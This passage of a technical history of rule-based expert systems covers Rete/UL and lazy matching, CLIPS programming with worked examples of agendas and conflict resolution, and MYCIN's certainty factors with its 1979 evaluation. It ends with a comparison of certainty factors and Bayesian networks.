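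This was surprising, because earlier studies of OPS5 programs had found that a change to working memory affected only 20 to 30 rules, however many the program had. Doorenbos thought this was probably because people divide a task into small subtasks, write a few rules for each, and begin those rules with a condition that names the subtask. R1's rules had this form. Soar's learned rules did not fall into such small groups, and with 100,000 of them, a change affected about 10,000 on average.

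Sharing nodes helped much more here than it had with hand-written rules. In earlier studies it cut the number of combinations the matcher built by at most a factor of 2, but in Doorenbos's systems the factor was between about 450 and 1,000. He expected TREAT to slow down too, because it does not share this work and must consider each affected rule separately.

Most of the remaining work in Rete was useless. When a fact enters an alpha memory, the matcher activates every join that reads from it, even if the join has nothing on its other side to compare with the fact. Doorenbos illustrates this with a simplified version of a program that classifies objects by six features, each with ten possible values. With a rule for every combination, the program has a million rules. A new fact giving the value of the sixth feature activates 100,000 joins, only one of which can produce a match. Each useless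 activation takes only a few machine instructions, but together they came to take up most of the run time.

His solution, *unlinking*, temporarily disconnects these joins. When the memory on one side of a join is empty, the matcher removes the join from the list of nodes that the other memory notifies. It puts the join back when the empty memory receives something. While the join is disconnected, the matcher spends no time on it, not even to check whether it has anything to do.

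If both memories are empty, the matcher cannot disconnect the join from both, because nothing would ever activate it again. Doorenbos's rule leaves it connected to whichever memory became empty first. He proved that, apart from possible one-time extra work for each new join, no other rule produces fewer useless activations.

He called the resulting algorithm Rete/UL. With 100,000 rules, it reduced the average number of useless activations per change from about 6,300 to 0.5, while about 14 activations per change were useful. Matching became 44 to 225 times as fast, with an average of 126. In six of the seven systems, match time no longer grew in proportion to the number of rules. Doorenbos let one of those six grow past a million rules and saw no significant slowdown.

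These results come from Soar programs with learned rules. A hand-written program in which each change affects 20 or 30 rules has far fewer useless activations to remove. However, Doorenbos mentions a seven-rule program that ran about five times as fast with a more general form of unlinking. Rete/UL also doesn't help when a single rule produces a million combinations.

### Lazy matching

Rete and TREAT both find every activation before the engine chooses one. Many never run, because an earlier action removes a fact they depend on or the program stops first. Miranker, Brant and colleagues (1990), in *On the Performance of Lazy Matching in Production Systems*, proposed building the choice into the search, so that the matcher finds only the activation that will run next. For the rule with a million combinations of orders, trucks and shelves, a lazy matcher could find the first without finding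 the other 999,999. If the program eventually runs them all, the matcher still has to find them all, but it never has to store them all at once. Miranker writes that LEAPS, the lazy algorithm he developed with David Brant, needs memory proportional only to the number of facts.

Lazy matching saves time only if the system has a policy that picks one activation. Soar runs every activation it finds, so Doorenbos could not use it in his test systems.

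Drools, an open-source rule engine for Java, has used a lazy algorithm called PHREAK since version 6, released in 2013. PHREAK draws on both LEAPS and Rete/UL. When a program adds or changes facts, the engine queues the changes instead of performing the joins immediately. A rule becomes a candidate only when there are facts for all its required conditions. The engine then takes the candidate with the highest priority and processes the queued changes for that rule together. This delays work on other rules, but unlike LEAPS, PHREAK can find many activations of the chosen rule at once.

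### R1's run times

R1, Digital's configuration program, shows how much these computing demands mattered in practice. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that R1 took an average of about 2.5 minutes of processor time per order on a PDP-10 at the end of 1979. By June 1980 the average had risen to 4 minutes because orders contained more components. Digital then asked for a feature that configured incomplete orders a second time, without the components whose prerequisites were missing. About a fifth of orders needed this, and the average rose to 5 minutes. In August R1 moved to a VAX-11/780, which tripled the average to about 15 minutes.

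Digital wanted R1 to configure an order in less than 2 minutes. Forgy had already begun rewriting the OPS5 interpreter in BLISS, a lower-level language than the Lisp of earlier versions, and timing studies suggested that an average order would take about 1.5 minutes on the same VAX. McDermott says configuring an order typically took about 1,000 steps, so R1 would speed up from roughly one step per second to eleven. This tenfold gain would come mainly from implementing the interpreter better, without changing R1's rules.

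Faster matching made larger rule bases practical and let companies run them on ordinary machines. It did not make the advice more accurate, because a correct matcher finds the same activations at any speed. When Digital's staff investigated faulty configurations in 1980, they found incorrect rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions and errors in the orders entered, all of which people had to correct.

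## CLIPS: writing and running a rule program

By 1984 the Artificial Intelligence Section at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston had built more than a dozen prototype expert systems, but few of them went into regular use. *What is CLIPS?*, the project's own history, attributes this largely to Lisp, the base language for nearly every expert-system tool of the time. Many conventional computers could not run Lisp, the tools and their hardware were expensive, and Lisp programs were hard to combine with software in other languages. The section asked vendors for a tool written in a conventional language such as C. Some vendors had begun converting their products, but prices were still high, most of the new versions ran on only a few kinds of computer, and expected delivery dates were discouraging.

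So the section wrote its own tool, the C Language Integrated Production System, or CLIPS. The first prototype took a little over two months in the spring of 1985. Its syntax closely followed part of ART, a commercial tool from Inference Corporation, to suit the systems the section was already developing. The team had no access to ART's source code and wrote everything from scratch. At first they mainly wanted to learn how such tools work, but they then found CLIPS to be an inexpensive tool for training. It became available outside NASA in the summer of 1986.

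Gary Riley designed the rule-based part of CLIPS, which uses the Rete algorithm. Riley's *CLIPS C Language Integrated Production System* reports more than 5,000 users around 1993. NASA and Air Force projects paid nothing, and others could buy the about 40,000 lines of source code for $350. A program written in C or another language could call CLIPS as a subroutine, so an expert system could be one small part of a larger program.

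NASA stopped developing CLIPS in 1996, and the software has been in the public domain since then. According to CLIPS's *About The Developer*, Riley has developed and maintained it independently since leaving NASA. He announced the current release, 6.4.2, on January 27, 2025, in *CLIPS Rule Based Programming Language*, the project's news page. In August 2026 a member of the CLIPS Expert System Group, a users' forum, posted new software for calling 6.4.2 from the language Rust. Riley is working on version 7.0, which adds a form of backward chaining. In February 2026, according to SourceForge's *Activity for CLIPS Rule Based Programming Language*, he said people could treat it as a beta release if they were willing to compile it themselves and put up with incomplete documentation.

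### A program with five rules

The desktop-computer order from the start can be written as a complete CLIPS program. In this version, a large power supply requires a larger case instead of an extra fan.

```
(deftemplate component
  (slot name) (slot type) (slot watts) (slot size))

(deffacts order
  (component (name card-1) (type graphics-card) (watts 300))
  (component (name case-1) (type case) (size small)))

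(defrule need-supply
  (component (type graphics-card) (watts ?w))
  (test (> ?w 200))
  =>
  (assert (requirement large-power-supply)))

(defrule add-supply
  ?r <- (requirement large-power-supply)
  =>
  (retract ?r)
  (assert (component (name supply-1) (type power-supply) (size large))))

(defrule enlarge-case
  (component (type power-supply) (size large))
  ?c <- (component (type case) (size small))
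  =>
  (modify ?c (size large)))

(defrule choose-box
  (declare (salience -10))
  (component (type case) (size ?s))
  =>
  (assert (box ?s)))

(defrule no-monitor
  (box ?)
  (not (component (type monitor)))
  =>
  (printout t "This order has no monitor." crlf))
```

The `deftemplate` at the top describes a class of facts and names their attributes, which CLIPS calls *slots*. The program also uses *ordered facts*, such as `(box large)`, which have no slot names. Section 2 of the CLIPS *Basic Programming Guide* points out that anyone reading an ordered fact has to know what each position holds. The ordered form is convenient for short facts but awkward for long ones.

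The `deffacts` block lists the program's initial facts. The `(reset)` command clears any old facts from working memory and adds these.

Each rule has its conditions above the arrow `=>` and its actions below. A name that begins with a question mark is a variable, and a question mark alone matches any single value. In `need-supply`, the variable `?w` takes the card's wattage, which the `test` line compares with 200. The notation `?r <-` saves a reference to the fact that matched a condition, so an action can remove or change that fact.

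Three commands change working memory. `assert` adds a fact, `retract` removes one, and `modify` changes some of a fact's slots. Asserting an exact copy of an existing fact normally has no effect.

### Running the program

CLIPS numbers the facts as they arrive, so after a reset the graphics card is f-1 and the case is f-2. The command `(agenda)` prints the waiting activations with the next one to run at the top, and `(run 1)` carries out the top one. Alternating the two commands gives the following agendas.

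```
After (reset)
    0      need-supply: f-1
    -10    choose-box: f-2

After need-supply, which adds f-3 (requirement large-power-supply)
    0      add-supply: f-3
    -10    choose-box: f-2

After add-supply, which removes f-3 and adds f-4, the power supply
    0      enlarge-case: f-4,f-2
    -10    choose-box: f-2

After enlarge-case, which changes f-2 to size large
    -10    choose-box: f-2

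After choose-box, which adds f-5 (box large)
    0      no-monitor: f-5,*

After no-monitor, which prints its message
    (empty)
```

The number on the left is the rule's *salience*, a priority the programmer sets. The names on the right are the facts that satisfy the rule's conditions, in the same order. The star marks a `not` condition that holds because CLIPS found no monitor.

The `choose-box` activation in the fourth agenda is new, although its line looks the same as in the first three. When `enlarge-case` changed the case from small to large, CLIPS withdrew the old activation and created another. The line looks the same because, since version 6.4, a modified fact has kept its number. Earlier versions gave it a new number, so the case would have become f-5.

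After `add-supply` removes the requirement, the conditions of `need-supply` still hold, because the card still draws 300 watts. If `need-supply` ran again, the two rules would alternate forever. CLIPS, like OPS5, prevents this by running each activation only once, which programmers call *refraction*.

Refraction can confuse beginners. The command `(matches need-supply)` would now list f-1 as a match but show no activations. Wu saw the same output while debugging the energy program and wrote that a newcomer might not work out how a match could exist without an activation.

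Because the engine watches the facts, a programmer does not have to decide when to check each rule. Riley illustrated this with a device that has overheated if any two of its sensors give bad readings. His C function loops through the pairs of sensors, and the programmer must call it every time a reading changes. In CLIPS the whole check is one rule:

```
(defrule Two-Sensors-are-Bad
  (Sensor (ID-number ?id) (status Bad))
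  (Sensor (ID-number ~?id) (status Bad))
  =>
  (assert (Device (status Overheated))))
```

The `~` means "anything except", so the second condition requires a different sensor. Two bad sensors produce two activations, but the second to run only repeats the same assertion. Riley acknowledged that a rule program generally runs more slowly than a procedural one, but he argued that the rule program needs much less code and that a careless procedural version could well be slower.

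### How CLIPS orders the agenda

The box rule has a salience of −10 so that it fires only once the case is final. Salience can range from −10,000 to 10,000 and defaults to 0 if a rule doesn't declare it. CLIPS places each new activation below all activations with higher salience and above all those with lower salience.

Without that declaration, `choose-box` runs first, because the case is the newer of the two starting facts. It runs again after the case changes, so the order ends up with both a small box and a large one, and the program prints the monitor message twice.

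CLIPS orders activations of equal salience using a conflict resolution strategy. Section 5 of the guide describes seven. *Depth*, the default, puts new activations on top, and *breadth* puts them at the bottom. Two others use a rule's *specificity*, the number of comparisons in its conditions. *Simplicity* favors lower specificity, and *complexity* favors higher. *LEX* and *MEA* come from OPS5 and use the recency of the facts. *Random* gives each activation a random number.

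To order two activations, LEX sorts the facts in each from newest to oldest and compares the lists position by position. The activation with the newer fact at the first difference goes first. If one list runs out before a difference appears, the activation with the longer list goes first, and specificity breaks any remaining tie. MEA first compares only the facts that matched each rule's first condition, and uses LEX if they are equally recent.

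The guide recommends depth for most programs. It says that simplicity, complexity and breadth are included largely for academic study, and that LEX and MEA help people convert OPS5 programs.

### When the order changes the result

Suppose a computer shop has one spare graphics card, which both a customer's order and a repair need. Each rule takes the card by retracting the fact that it is available:

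```
(defrule fill-order
  (order desktop paid)
  ?c <- (card spare)
  =>
  (retract ?c)
  (assert (card-used-for order)))

(defrule fill-repair
  ?c <- (card spare)
  (repair laptop)
  =>
  (retract ?c)
  (assert (card-used-for repair)))
```

Three facts arrive in turn: f-1 `(card spare)`, f-2 `(order desktop paid)` and f-3 `(repair laptop)`. Under the default strategy, the agenda is:

```
0      fill-repair: f-1,f-3
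0      fill-order: f-2,f-1
```

The repair gets the card. When `fill-repair` retracts f-1, CLIPS removes `fill-order` from the agenda because one of that rule's conditions no longer holds. `fill-order` never fires, so the customer's order goes unfilled. CLIPS gives no warning, since both rules have worked as written. Under other conflict resolution strategies, the same rules and facts result in the card going to the order.

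| Strategy | Who gets the card | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Repair | Its activation is newer |
| Breadth | Order | Its activation is older |
| Simplicity | Repair | Its rule makes 4 comparisons, against 5 for the order |
| Complexity | Order | Its rule makes 5 comparisons, against 4 for the repair |
| LEX | Repair | Its newest fact is f-3, against f-2 for the order |
| MEA | Order | Its first condition matched f-2, against f-1 for the repair |
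| Random | Either | The random numbers decide |

None of these reasons reflects whether an order matters more than a repair. Under complexity, the result depends on the added word "paid" in one condition. Under MEA, it depends on the sequence in which the rule's author wrote the conditions. Under depth, it depends on the sequence of data entry, so the order would have got the card if a clerk had entered the repair first.

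The result is even less predictable if the order and the repair are already waiting when the card comes in. A single new fact then creates both activations, and depth and breadth cannot separate them. *Section 5* describes the choice between them as arbitrary but not random. It can depend on the sequence in which the programmer defined the rules and on the internals of that CLIPS version, and the guide tells programmers not to rely on it. A shop could test the program many times, always see the order get the card, and then see the repair get it after upgrading CLIPS.

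The guide's remedy is to write rules so that if two have the same salience and can be active at the same time, it does not matter which runs first. Programmers can look for violations by switching to the random strategy and running the program repeatedly. Setting the random seed lets them replay a run that went wrong. Random runs can reveal a conflict only if the test facts activate both rules at the same time.

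Joseph Giarratano's *CLIPS User's Guide* warns about the same problem. It advises anyone running another developer's program to check that the settings match, because the wrong strategy can make the program inefficient or even incorrect. It also advises developers to write the settings into the program itself.

### Putting the procedure back

The usual fix for the shop is to give `fill-order` a salience of 10. Orders then come before repairs under every strategy, and a reader can see that the programmer intended this. *Section 5* recommends salience over the strategies because, with an implicit strategy, a later programmer cannot tell whether the original author planned the rule order or got it by luck.

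Salience becomes hard to follow as the number of values grows. To choose between a salience of 40 and 60 for a rule, its author must know about every other rule that might compete with it. The guide says that a well-designed program rarely needs more than five to ten values, and that dozens can be as confusing as relying on a conflict resolution strategy.

Another method is to add a *control fact* that records the current stage of the work. In the shop, `fill-order` would have the extra condition `(phase orders)`, and `fill-repair` would have `(phase repairs)`. A third rule moves the program from one stage to the next:

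```
(defrule orders-done
  (declare (salience -10))
  ?p <- (phase orders)
  =>
  (retract ?p)
  (assert (phase repairs)))
```

Its low salience makes it wait until no order can use the card. The shop now handles orders first and repairs second, as an ordinary program would, but that sequence is spread over three rules. A paid order that arrives after the switch has to wait until another rule changes the phase back, even if a card is available. CLIPS also lets programmers group rules into *modules*, each with its own agenda, and run one group before another. This keeps the control facts out of the rules' conditions, but the programmer still has to specify the sequence.

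In *ECLIPS*, Homeier and Le called using data for control in this way "inherently flawed". They proposed extending CLIPS with backward chaining, so that the engine itself would keep track of its goals. Their criticism fits programs that use control facts to imitate a search for an answer better than it fits the shop, where the owner wants orders handled first.

Giarratano notes that a programmer could avoid conflict resolution by making sure that only one rule is ever active, but then the task suits a sequential program and there is no reason to write it in rules. Rules are most useful when many of them can run in any order. Most real programs also have some steps that must come in sequence, and those steps become harder to track as the rule base grows, as Digital found with XCON.

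### Withdrawing conclusions

Salience makes the computer-order program choose the right box on its first run, but it does not help if the order changes later. Suppose the customer replaces the large case with a tower. `choose-box` runs again and adds `(box tower)`, but `(box large)` stays in working memory because CLIPS normally keeps no link between a conclusion and the facts that led to it.

A programmer can create that link by putting `logical` around a condition:

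```
(defrule choose-box
  (declare (salience -10))
  (logical (component (type case) (size ?s)))
  =>
  (assert (box ?s)))
```

The box now depends on the case. When the case changes, CLIPS retracts `(box large)` automatically, and `choose-box` then adds `(box tower)`. The programmer does not need another rule to remove outdated boxes.

A fact can have several independent sources of support, and CLIPS removes it only when the last one is gone. In an example from *Section 5*, two rules both conclude g and h from different facts. When a fact that one rule depends on is removed, g and h remain because the other rule still supports them. The user then asserts h directly, which makes it unconditional. When a fact that the second rule depends on is also removed, CLIPS withdraws g but keeps h. A careless direct assertion can therefore stop CLIPS from removing a fact automatically, without any visible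 change when the assertion is made.

Logical dependencies cannot undo other kinds of action. Without its salience, the new version of `choose-box` still leaves only the large box at the end, because CLIPS withdraws the small one when the case changes. But the program has already printed its monitor message for the small box, and it prints the message again for the large one, so a rule that sent a purchase order instead of printing a message would have sent two.

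The dependency can also be broader than the programmer intends. In *A few remarks about Clips70x* (2024), a thread on the users' forum, CLIPS's support staff used a rule that concludes a point is on the x-axis if its y-coordinate is 0. When they used `modify` to change the point's x-coordinate from 6 to 8, CLIPS withdrew the conclusion even though y was still 0. As with matching, `modify` affects every rule that depends on the fact, whichever slot has changed. The rule can run again and restore its conclusion, but other rules may respond to the missing conclusion before it does. Version 7.0 is due to add an `update` command that affects only patterns mentioning a changed slot. In the same demonstration, `update` left the conclusion in place.

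### CLIPS at work

The CLIPS website lists 13 notable applications that their developers presented at conferences between 1989 and 2005. They include programs for training Space Shuttle flight controllers, cutting airline schedules during severe disruptions, and classifying ultrasonic scans of railway tracks. At the first CLIPS conference, in 1990, Richard O'Donnell of the Geophysics Laboratory at Hanscom Air Force Base presented MOM, a program that checks weather observers' reports for errors that could spoil computer forecasts.

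In NASA's *First CLIPS Conference Proceedings* (1990), Major John F. Mack describes a US Army program for checking staffing documents and reports measured results. These documents set out how many people of each rank an installation should have, and some had more than 10,000 records. Analysts at the Army's training command checked them by hand against written rules. Mack thought the size of the job caused mistakes and left the analysts too little time for policy questions.

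Some of the rules describe a fault directly, such as an officer working for another officer of the same grade. Others give the right grade for a particular job, such as captain for a company commander. Mack first wrote a separate CLIPS rule for each job, then noticed that these rules all had the same form. He moved the grades into a database and replaced the separate rules with a single rule that reports any record whose grade differs from the one in the database.

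This let analysts change the standards without changing the rules. For example, to see what would happen if majors replaced lieutenant colonels as battalion commanders at the Army's service schools, an analyst could edit the database and run the check again.

The single rule also produced false alarms. A service school's action officer may be a major or a captain, so the database has an entry for each. A captain in that job matches one entry but differs from the other, so the rule reports a fault. Mack added a later step that deletes the report if it finds an entry permitting the reported grade.

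That step has to come after the check and before the program prints its results. Mack controlled the sequence with phase facts like the shop's and divided the work into eight phases, from loading the data to cleaning up. The program repeats six of them for each unit in the document. Both rules he printed in full begin with a condition naming the current phase.

On a personal computer with 640 kilobytes of memory, the program took about 25 minutes to review 10,000 records. A typical review by hand took 40 hours of work, so Mack claimed an improvement of almost 100 to 1. That ratio compares computer time with human time and leaves out the hours that analysts still spent studying the reported faults. He also gave no figures for how many faults the program or the analysts missed. His claim that the program was more consistent is easier to accept, because it applied the same rules to every record.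 He built the program in less than three months.

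## Uncertain rules: MYCIN's certainty factors

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules rarely stated conclusions with certainty. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the Stanford group's book, they said that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. Mack's rules could state their conclusions flatly because an Army staffing record either shows the right grade or doesn't. DENDRAL's rules also had no need to express uncertainty, because they treated each event in the mass spectrometer as either happening or not.

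The MYCIN team therefore attached a *certainty factor* (CF) to each uncertain conclusion. This number runs from −1, when the evidence disproves the conclusion, through 0, when the evidence has no bearing on it, to 1, when the evidence proves it. The factor on a rule measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is. Each fact in working memory also carried a factor. Davis and King give the example of an organism that MYCIN had identified as *E. coli* with a factor of 0.8. The same organism could have several competing identities, each with its own factor.

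The team had first planned to combine probabilities using Bayes' theorem, as most medical diagnosis programs did. The theorem updates the probability of a disease after a finding, based on how often the finding occurs with and without the disease. Adams (1976) explained in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that there were too few data to estimate these probabilities, and that a realistic program needed an unmanageable number of them even if its builders assumed that the findings were independent. A physician could more easily give one number per rule.

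### From a question to a certainty factor

MYCIN chained backward from the question of which organisms might be causing an infection. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, follows one consultation through a rule about steroids, shown here without the third organism it names:

```
Rule 543  IF    the infection is meningitis
          AND   only circumstantial evidence is available
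          AND   the infection is bacterial
          AND   the patient is receiving corticosteroids
          THEN  the organism may be E. coli (0.4)
                or Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
```

The physician told MYCIN that the patient was not a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. From that answer, two other rules established that the patient had not received corticosteroids, so Rule 543 failed. MYCIN then tried the other rules about the organism, since any of them might add support.

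When a rule's conditions do hold, but not with certainty, MYCIN needs three formulas:

```
Conjunction   CF(A and B) = the smaller of CF(A) and CF(B)

Chaining      CF(conclusion) = CF(rule) × CF(premise)
              (0 if CF(premise) is negative)

Combination   of x and y, from two rules with the same conclusion:
              both positive     x + y − xy
              both negative     x + y + xy
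              opposite signs    (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)
```

Suppose a second patient certainly has meningitis and there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. MYCIN has concluded that the infection is bacterial with a factor of 0.8, and the physician reports steroid use with a factor of 0.9. The premise of Rule 543 gets the smallest of the four values, 0.8. The rule then supports *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

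If another rule supports *E. coli* with 0.5, the combined factor is 0.32 + 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.66. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.32 and 1. If a third rule counts against *E. coli* with −0.3, the combined factor drops to 0.36 / 0.7, or about 0.51.

The formula for opposite signs corrects a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favorable rules might bring the total in favor to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN acted on a premise only if its value exceeded 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel any amount of support. Van Melle's new formula, in use from about 1977, gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

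MYCIN could also give a conclusion different certainty factors depending on how equivalent rules were written. Its rule format discouraged "or" between conditions, so an author who wanted "if A or B or C, then D" wrote three rules. If each rule has a factor of 0.4 and all three conditions are certain, the rules together give D a factor of 0.78. A single rule with "or" and the same factor would give D 0.4, because MYCIN uses only the largest factor among conditions joined by "or". The team knew about the discrepancy but never felt a clear need to fix it.

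### Counting the same evidence twice

The combination formula depends on an assumption that does not appear in the rules. Testing the formula against probabilities requires a way to convert between certainty factors and probabilities. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out which conversions are possible. One of them reproduces MYCIN's combination formula exactly. It uses the *likelihood ratio* of a finding, which is the finding's frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. For a ratio L of 1 or more, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/L.

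Under this translation, x + y − xy amounts to multiplying the two likelihood ratios. That is valid under Bayes' theorem only if the two findings are independent among patients with the disease and also among patients without it.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have an infection. A culture is positive for 80 of the infected patients and 20 of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a certainty factor of 0.75. The rule base has two rules with this factor. One uses the laboratory's report, and the other uses the physician's note, which only repeats the report. The table compares this case with two less extreme ones, in which each finding alone still has a factor of 0.75.

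| Source of the two findings | Infected patients with both | Uninfected patients with both | Actual chance of infection | Correct factor | Factor from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One culture, recorded twice | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Two readings of one slide | 72 | 12 | 86% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Two independent tests | 64 | 4 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The formula gives 0.94 every time because its only inputs are the two factors of 0.75. This is correct for independent tests, but for the duplicated culture it implies that about 6 in 100 patients with the finding are uninfected, when the true number is 20.

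A rule writer can avoid the error by merging the two rules, but only after noticing that they share a source. This undercuts the idea that someone can add a rule without looking at the others. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1988) distinguished the form of rules from their meaning. Uncertain rules are written separately, but the right strength for one usually depends on what the others already cover.

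### The blinded evaluation of 1979

Whether MYCIN gave good advice is a separate question. An early test on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a stricter test for meningitis, in which the judges didn't know which advice was MYCIN's. This blinding mattered because Victor Yu had developed the meningitis rules himself.

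A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment and entered only that information into MYCIN. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they liked. The treatment the county hospital had given was the tenth prescription for each case.

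Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The specialists saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
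|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of 80, and the overall statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equal. The result supports the view that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases, but not that it prescribed better. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs. The county hospital's physicians also covered every treatable organism, but often by prescribing several drugs. In six cases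 they gave two or three when one or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues used only ten cases because each evaluator had to work through every case and rate every prescription. They chose hard cases because routine ones would not have tested the prescribers fully.

MYCIN still never entered routine clinical use. The study measured the quality of its advice when researchers gave it complete, prepared summaries. Yu and colleagues left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program, whether it would help their patients, and what its cost and legal implications would be. The program also covered only blood infections, meningitis and cystitis, so it could not help a physician treating pneumonia.

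MYCIN also took work to use. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the physician types in the patient's current drugs and how each is given before MYCIN asks about headaches, at question 14. The program ran on a large shared research computer, not on equipment already in hospital wards. A busy physician would have had to find a terminal and enter a case to get advice that a nearby specialist could give in conversation.

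### How much the numbers mattered

Before the evaluation, the team had begun to suspect that MYCIN's good advice did not depend much on its exact factors. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on the same ten meningitis cases. They rounded the factor on every rule to a coarser scale and ran the cases again. With five intervals, for example, each positive factor was rounded to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

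| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

When certainty factors were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN changed its list of likely organisms in nine cases but kept the same treatment in seven. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, so it multiplied few factors together. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so MYCIN did not use the combination formula. And one drug can cover many organisms, so the list can change without affecting the prescription.

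Clancey and Cooper never changed the combination formula, so they did not directly test its assumption that pieces of evidence are independent. Still, if treatment recommendations hold up under such rough changes to the factors, they would probably hold up under a moderate amount of double counting too. This is partly because one antibiotic can often treat several organisms. A program that had to name the single most likely organism would have tolerated much less error.

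The 0.2 threshold was a weak point. In February 1976 the team argued by email about Yu's meningitis rules, many of which had factors between 0.05 and 0.2. Yu meant these small pieces of evidence to add up until they crossed the threshold. Clancey objected that MYCIN was insensitive to changes in factors above 0.2 but very sensitive to changes below it. He argued that anyone who adjusted a small factor to improve the program's behavior was therefore no longer writing an independent rule. Jan Aikins, also in the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making Yu's rules perform worse.

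The numbers also lacked a single meaning. Some factors came from published statistics, but most combined probability with the seriousness of a mistake. The rule suggesting *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient had extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The factor does not show how much of its weight reflects the organism's likelihood and how much reflects the danger of missing it, which is one of several things MYCIN's rules left unstated.

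### Bayesian networks

The theoretical objections began with the team's original definition. For evidence in favor, the certainty factor was the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed:

```
CF = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)
```

Adams showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, their factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher factor.

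Heckerman found that the definition also clashed with the combination formula. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 40%, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another has −0.5. Under the definition, the −0.5 finding removes half of the current probability. Applying the favorable finding first gives 82% and then 41%, while applying the unfavorable one first gives 20% and then 76%. MYCIN's formula gives the same result in either order, so it cannot follow from the definition. Heckerman kept the properties the team had wanted from the formula and built his likelihood-ratio definitions to fit them.

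This repaired the definition but showed how restrictive the formula was. The formula requires independence that generally cannot hold when there are more than two competing hypotheses, and MYCIN considered many competing organisms.

Chaining has a different problem, which Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates with a burglar alarm. Two neighbors phone Mr. Holmes to say that his alarm is sounding. The rules give their calls factors of 0.5 and 0.9 as evidence for the alarm, which combine to 0.95. A third rule says that an alarm indicates a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.94. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. A rule from earthquakes to alarms raises the alarm's factor, which raises the burglary's factor to 0.99. But the burglary's factor should fall, because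 the earthquake explains the alarm.

Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary does not solve this. The rule would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even if nobody had phoned, when news of an earthquake should make no difference. To get every case right, he would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news.

A *Bayesian network* (Heckerman calls it a belief network) handles the case without those extra rules. It is a graph with one node for each uncertain event and an arrow from each event to any event it directly affects. Here, burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, the alarm has an arrow to each neighbor's call, and the earthquake has an arrow to the newscast. Each node has a small table of probabilities that depend only on the nodes with arrows into it. The alarm's table, for example, has four entries, including 0.95 for a burglary alone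 and 0.2 for an earthquake alone. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of events, and any other probability involving these events can be calculated from sums of these probabilities.

The network needs 12 numbers, while a full table for six yes-or-no events would need 63. Heckerman's values give these results:

| What Holmes knows | Chance that the alarm sounded | Chance of a burglary |
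|---|---|---|
| Both neighbors phoned | 17% | about 1 in 630 |
| Both phoned, and the radio reports an earthquake | 73% | about 1 in 1,700 |

The alarm becomes more likely and the burglary less likely, which no chain of positive certainty factors can produce. If Holmes hears only the newscast, the chance of a burglary stays at 1 in 10,000.

Bayesian networks also let experts state what they know from cause to symptom, whereas MYCIN's rules had to run from symptom to cause. Heckerman argues that physicians are more comfortable estimating how often a disease produces a symptom, and that this number is more stable because it does not depend on how common other diseases are. A network's builder can get the probabilities from an expert, as in the Holmes example, or learn them from past cases.

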